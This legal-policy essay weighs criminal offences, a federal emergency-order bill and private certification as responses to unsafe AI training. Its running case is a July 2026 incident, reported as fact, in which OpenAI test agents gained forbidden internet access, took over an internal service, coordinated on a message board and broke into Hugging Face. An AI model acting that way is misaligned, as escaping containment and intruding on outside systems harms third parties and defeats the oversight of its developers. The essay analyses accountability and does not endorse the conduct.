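On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. None of the three had a doctor's licence. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the court also found that they had forged ethics review papers and used them to recruit couples.

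He Jiankui's forgery was good evidence that he knew his experiment wouldn't have passed a real review, though it wasn't the crime itself. A lab that faked an outside evaluator's approval would leave the same kind of evidence. The case also shows that a court can punish a dangerous experiment without waiting for an injury, since prosecutors didn't have to prove that the edits had made the children ill.

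The whole conviction rested on a licence requirement, but nobody needs a licence to train or test an AI model, so no lab can commit the equivalent offence. Even in China the charge fitted the conduct poorly, because the offence covers only people without medical qualifications, and a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have escaped conviction for it.

China's new offence, in force since March 2021, fixed that. It covers anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven in especially serious cases. The offence doesn't ban editing embryos in a laboratory, so scientists can continue most of their research.

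This is a decent model for AI, but only if lawmakers can find a similarly clear act to ban. Implanting an embryo happens at a definite moment, whereas "training a dangerous model" could describe months of ordinary work. A closer equivalent would be running a hacking test with the safety filters off on machines that can reach the internet. If that were banned, labs could still run the same test in a sealed network.

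### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a broader offence that only companies could commit. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. They wouldn't have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include using it inside the company.

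The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. He expects a prosecution to become a public trial of the company's safeguards.

His model is the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which followed similar offences for bribery and tax evasion. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery, rejecting its argument that its general policies on honesty were adequate for a business its size. A lab that could show a jury only a well-written safety framework might also be convicted.

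The British fraud offence requires a person associated with the company to have committed fraud, so someone has a guilty mind even if the company's directors don't. Slabe's offence replaces the fraud with harm done by a machine, so nobody involved needs to have intended anything wrong. It therefore has to rely on the size of the harm to separate criminal cases from ordinary accidents, but Slabe doesn't say how large the harm must be.

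American legislatures could probably reverse the burden of proof in this way. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. The Court warned that such reversals have limits, and a company would argue that carelessness is the core of Slabe's offence, so the state should have to prove it. Slabe also points out that Congress already criminalises some failures of prevention. For example, TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its inadequate controls on money laundering, although that offence requires a wilful failure.

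### The July 2026 incident under Slabe's offence

Whether the first element is met depends on the threshold. The second looks easy to prove, because OpenAI developed the agents that broke into Hugging Face and was using them internally. A careful drafter would still state that testing counts as deployment.

| Possible threshold | Did the July incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access to an outsider's computer | Yes |
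| $5,000 of loss, as in federal hacking law | Almost certainly |
| $10 million of loss | Unclear, because there is no public figure for Hugging Face's losses |
| One death or serious injury | No |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, as in the state frontier AI laws | No |

If the incident met the threshold, OpenAI would have to defend its precautions. It could show that it isolated the agents and fixed the weaknesses it had found before restarting the tests on 7 July. It would have more trouble explaining why it left out the automatic review of agents' actions, or why it restarted so soon after losing control of an internal system. A jury would probably convict on those facts, though OpenAI might have evidence that isn't public.

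Under the proposed offence, it would also matter much less whether OpenAI's leaders knew about the agents' message board. For most existing crimes, prosecutors would have to show that someone whose knowledge counts as the company's had noticed the danger. Under this offence, a failure to pass warnings to the leadership would itself be evidence of poor precautions.

A very low threshold would create too many potential crimes. By 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 third parties of misaligned activity by its models, and some of those incidents may have been trivial. But a threshold of 50 deaths would make the offence useless until after a disaster. A sensible compromise might combine a moderate financial threshold with a lower one for hospitals, power grids and banks, the targets Slabe worries about most.

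### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products are involved in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the law would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product. It would target companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's business in Florida.

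Uthmeier argued that when a product takes part in a crime, "the company that built it is not a bystander", according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). His office didn't release the full text of the legislation or say what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent. He did say his office was examining how much executives knew about chatbot-related crimes and how involved they were (WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026)).

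Whether the law is reasonable could depend on the mental element it omits. If Florida required proof that executives knowingly tolerated the danger, the offence would resemble existing crimes. If it required no fault, a careful company could be guilty because one user among millions misled its chatbot. As Slabe notes, American courts presume that a crime requires fault when the penalties and stigma are severe, so a Florida court might add the missing requirement.

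The proposal also fits escaped test agents poorly. Uthmeier's examples mostly involve a person who commits a crime with a chatbot's help. Nobody appears to have intended the July break-in, so there may have been no crime for OpenAI's agents to take part in. To reach such cases, Florida would have to cover conduct that would be criminal if a human did it, as Ramakrishnan's proposals for negligence law do.

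OpenAI promised in an April statement to prioritise safety while balancing privacy and other civil liberties. Florida's legislature won't consider a bill before its regular session in March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

### Prison for breaching a federal order

No bill in Congress appears to make it a crime to train a model without a licence. The closest is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would make it a crime to continue training after the government has ordered a company to stop.

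The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe much as the state laws do. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

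Anyone who wilfully violated an order, or wilfully directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. Companies could also owe civil penalties of up to $10 million a day. An executive who told staff to keep training a suspended model under a new name could be prosecuted, because by default the order would also cover modified versions of the model.

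This structure avoids the fair-warning problem raised by any attempt to stretch an endangerment law to cover AI. The company would have a written order identifying the model, the danger and what it must stop doing. But the bill gives companies limited protection against a mistaken order. A company could request a hearing before the Commerce Department, which would then have 30 days to decide. Until the Secretary issued a final order, the company could challenge the provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. For several weeks, an engineer could apparently risk prison for breaching an order that no court could review on any other ground.

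The bill would also require large developers to register, though not to obtain a licence. They would have to pay a fee and, as in New York, file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model. A developer that failed to comply would owe a civil penalty of $10,000 a day, but nobody could be imprisoned for it.

### The rest of the FRONTIER bill

Most of the bill is about oversight, with stricter duties for larger companies.

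| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or begun to | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report when releasing a model |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; register; get an annual audit |
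| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also pay for continuous assessment by a government-licensed verifier |

This is considerably stronger than the state laws in some respects. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer comply by promising very little. The licensed verifiers would have to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not just whether it had followed its own framework.

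The bill would also close most of the reporting gap that the July incident exposed. It would require a report within 72 hours of "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents with forbidden internet access around 26 May. If that counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have owed a report by about the end of May, six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 July. OpenAI could have disputed this, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". But even if the duty began only on 5 July, when responders found that something had taken over an internal service, the report would have been due by 8 July, two days before the break-in.

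The Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment, because OpenAI is surely large enough for the top tier. An emergency order would have been much harder to justify, since nothing known at the time pointed to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

Other parts of the bill are weaker than state law. California bans careless falsehoods about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, but the bill penalises false statements only in particular documents. These include large developers' disclosure statements, the largest developers' reports to the government on their verifiers' findings, and the reports that developers publish when they release a model. For release reports, the penalty applies only if the developer knows the statement is false. Licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim could sue only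 for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused it.

### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. This explanation from the sponsors makes it difficult for a state to argue that a law already in force isn't "new".

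The timing is a bigger problem, because the ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers wouldn't need a federal safety framework until a year later. California could therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework requirement months before anything replaced it.

States would keep "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. California could almost certainly continue to sue OpenAI for deception and public nuisance, and a victim could still sue for negligence. California could probably no longer use a breach of SB 53 to prove an unlawful business practice, because that would use another statute to enforce state rules on a subject reserved for the federal government.

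New state crimes would also mostly survive, since the three areas don't include a duty to prevent harm. Florida could pass Uthmeier's proposal, and California could adopt Slabe's offence. But a state probably couldn't require a licence for training, because the bill's description of audits includes any requirement relating to catastrophic risk that makes approval a condition of developing a model.

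Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action as of 9 September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containment in response to the July incident, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

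### Harm, danger or breach of a licence

Legislators can choose how early a crime begins. If a lab runs a test without permission, lets agents reach a hospital's network and then injures a patient, the law could make any of those three steps the offence.

| What triggers the offence | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Slabe's proposal | Prosecutors can point to a victim | It may come too late, and depends partly on luck |
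| Danger | Reckless endangerment | It covers near misses | The size of the risk is hard to prove |
| Breach of a licence or order | The FRONTIER bill's emergency orders | The breach is easy to identify | Someone first has to write good rules and check compliance |

An offence triggered by harm works best for medium-sized accidents. It can't do much about a catastrophe, because a conviction afterwards wouldn't help the people killed, and a company that expects to avoid causing harm nine times out of ten may accept the risk. An offence triggered by danger treats equally dangerous labs the same whether or not harm results, but experts whose estimates of catastrophic risk differ by a factor of a thousand would give a jury very little help.

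Licensing avoids both problems by making it an offence to act without permission. In the United States, for example, someone who knowingly possesses anthrax bacteria without the required registration can get up to five years in prison, even if the bacteria never leave a locked freezer. Prosecutors don't have to estimate the chance of an outbreak. The drawback is that people can be punished for harmless paperwork failures, and a dangerous experiment can be legal because it is licensed.

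For unsafe training, the most promising offence is probably a narrow version of the last kind, without a general licence. It would criminalise knowingly running a specified type of dangerous test without specified containment. It would cover fewer cases than Slabe's offence, but engineers would know before a test whether it was legal.

### The case against new crimes

Companies would object first that they can't know what "reasonable precautions" means. A jury that has just heard about a disaster may think it was unreasonable to omit almost any safeguard, and under Slabe's proposal the company would have to persuade the jury otherwise. Britain reduced this problem by publishing guidance on its fraud offence about ten months before the offence took effect. A government could publish similar guidance on containment fairly soon. Guidance on alignment would be much harder to write, because nobody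 yet knows which precautions are enough.

Criminal liability could also discourage labs from disclosing accidents. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI and with dozens of other offences. A jury acquitted him of lying but convicted him on 47 counts, mostly about research money, and he went to prison for two years. Other scientists could reasonably have concluded that not reporting a problem was safer.

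This objection is serious because much of the public evidence about July came from OpenAI itself. Lawmakers could reduce the damage by promising leniency to companies that report early and by making it a separate crime to hide an incident. Slabe's defence also gives labs a reason to investigate and keep records, because a company without evidence of its precautions would lose.

How much an offence would deter research depends on how broad it is. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly because AI has many more beneficial uses than activities such as transporting nuclear waste, so convicting careful labs would deter valuable work. A rule about sealed networks would deter very little research, but a vague offence of creating a dangerous model might lead labs to stop testing for dangerous abilities, which would reduce safety.

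Selective prosecution is harder to prevent. Only about a dozen companies are large enough to matter, and their executives are often political allies or opponents of the people who would decide whether to charge them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions similar to OpenAI's, so a prosecutor who charged only one of the three would need a good explanation. Courts rarely help, because *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) requires a defendant to show that prosecutors spared similar people and had a discriminatory motive. Requiring a senior official's consent to each prosecution, as Britain's Bribery Act does, would make careless charges less likely but wouldn't stop a politically motivated official.

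Developers might also move their most dangerous work abroad. This seems unlikely if the law only requires better containment, which costs far less than moving a research team and a data centre, but more plausible if one country bans whole training runs. A country can extend its offences to foreign conduct by companies that do business within its borders, as Britain does for failure to prevent bribery, but its investigators would still need help from abroad to get the evidence.

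### Ball's alternative of private certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes a reward instead of a criminal penalty. Governments would authorise private bodies to certify developers who meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

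Suppose a customer uses a certified lab's model to steal $3 million from a bank. The bank could sue the customer but not the lab. In exchange for this protection, the lab would have let the certifier check how it secures its models and watches for illegal requests.

Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost and technical standards, because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. The danger is that they would compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were paid by the banks selling mortgage securities, and gave top ratings to many bad ones. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and governments would oversee the certifiers.

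He also argues that rules should apply to the whole company, not to individual models, since models change constantly. Company-wide rules would help with unsafe training, because a certifier could examine internal tests and prototypes that the company never meant to release.

But the legal protection has little to do with those tests. No customer misused anything in July, so certification wouldn't have protected OpenAI from a suit by Hugging Face. A developer worried mainly about its own escaped agents would have little reason to join, and one that expected to fail the inspection could stay out. The FRONTIER bill would instead make outside assessment compulsory for the largest developers and give the legal protection to the assessors.

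Ball's scheme could still work alongside a criminal offence. If Slabe's proposal became law, a company could use a recent certificate as evidence that it had taken reasonable precautions. Courts shouldn't treat the certificate as conclusive, though, because a company could then avoid conviction by choosing the most lenient certifier.
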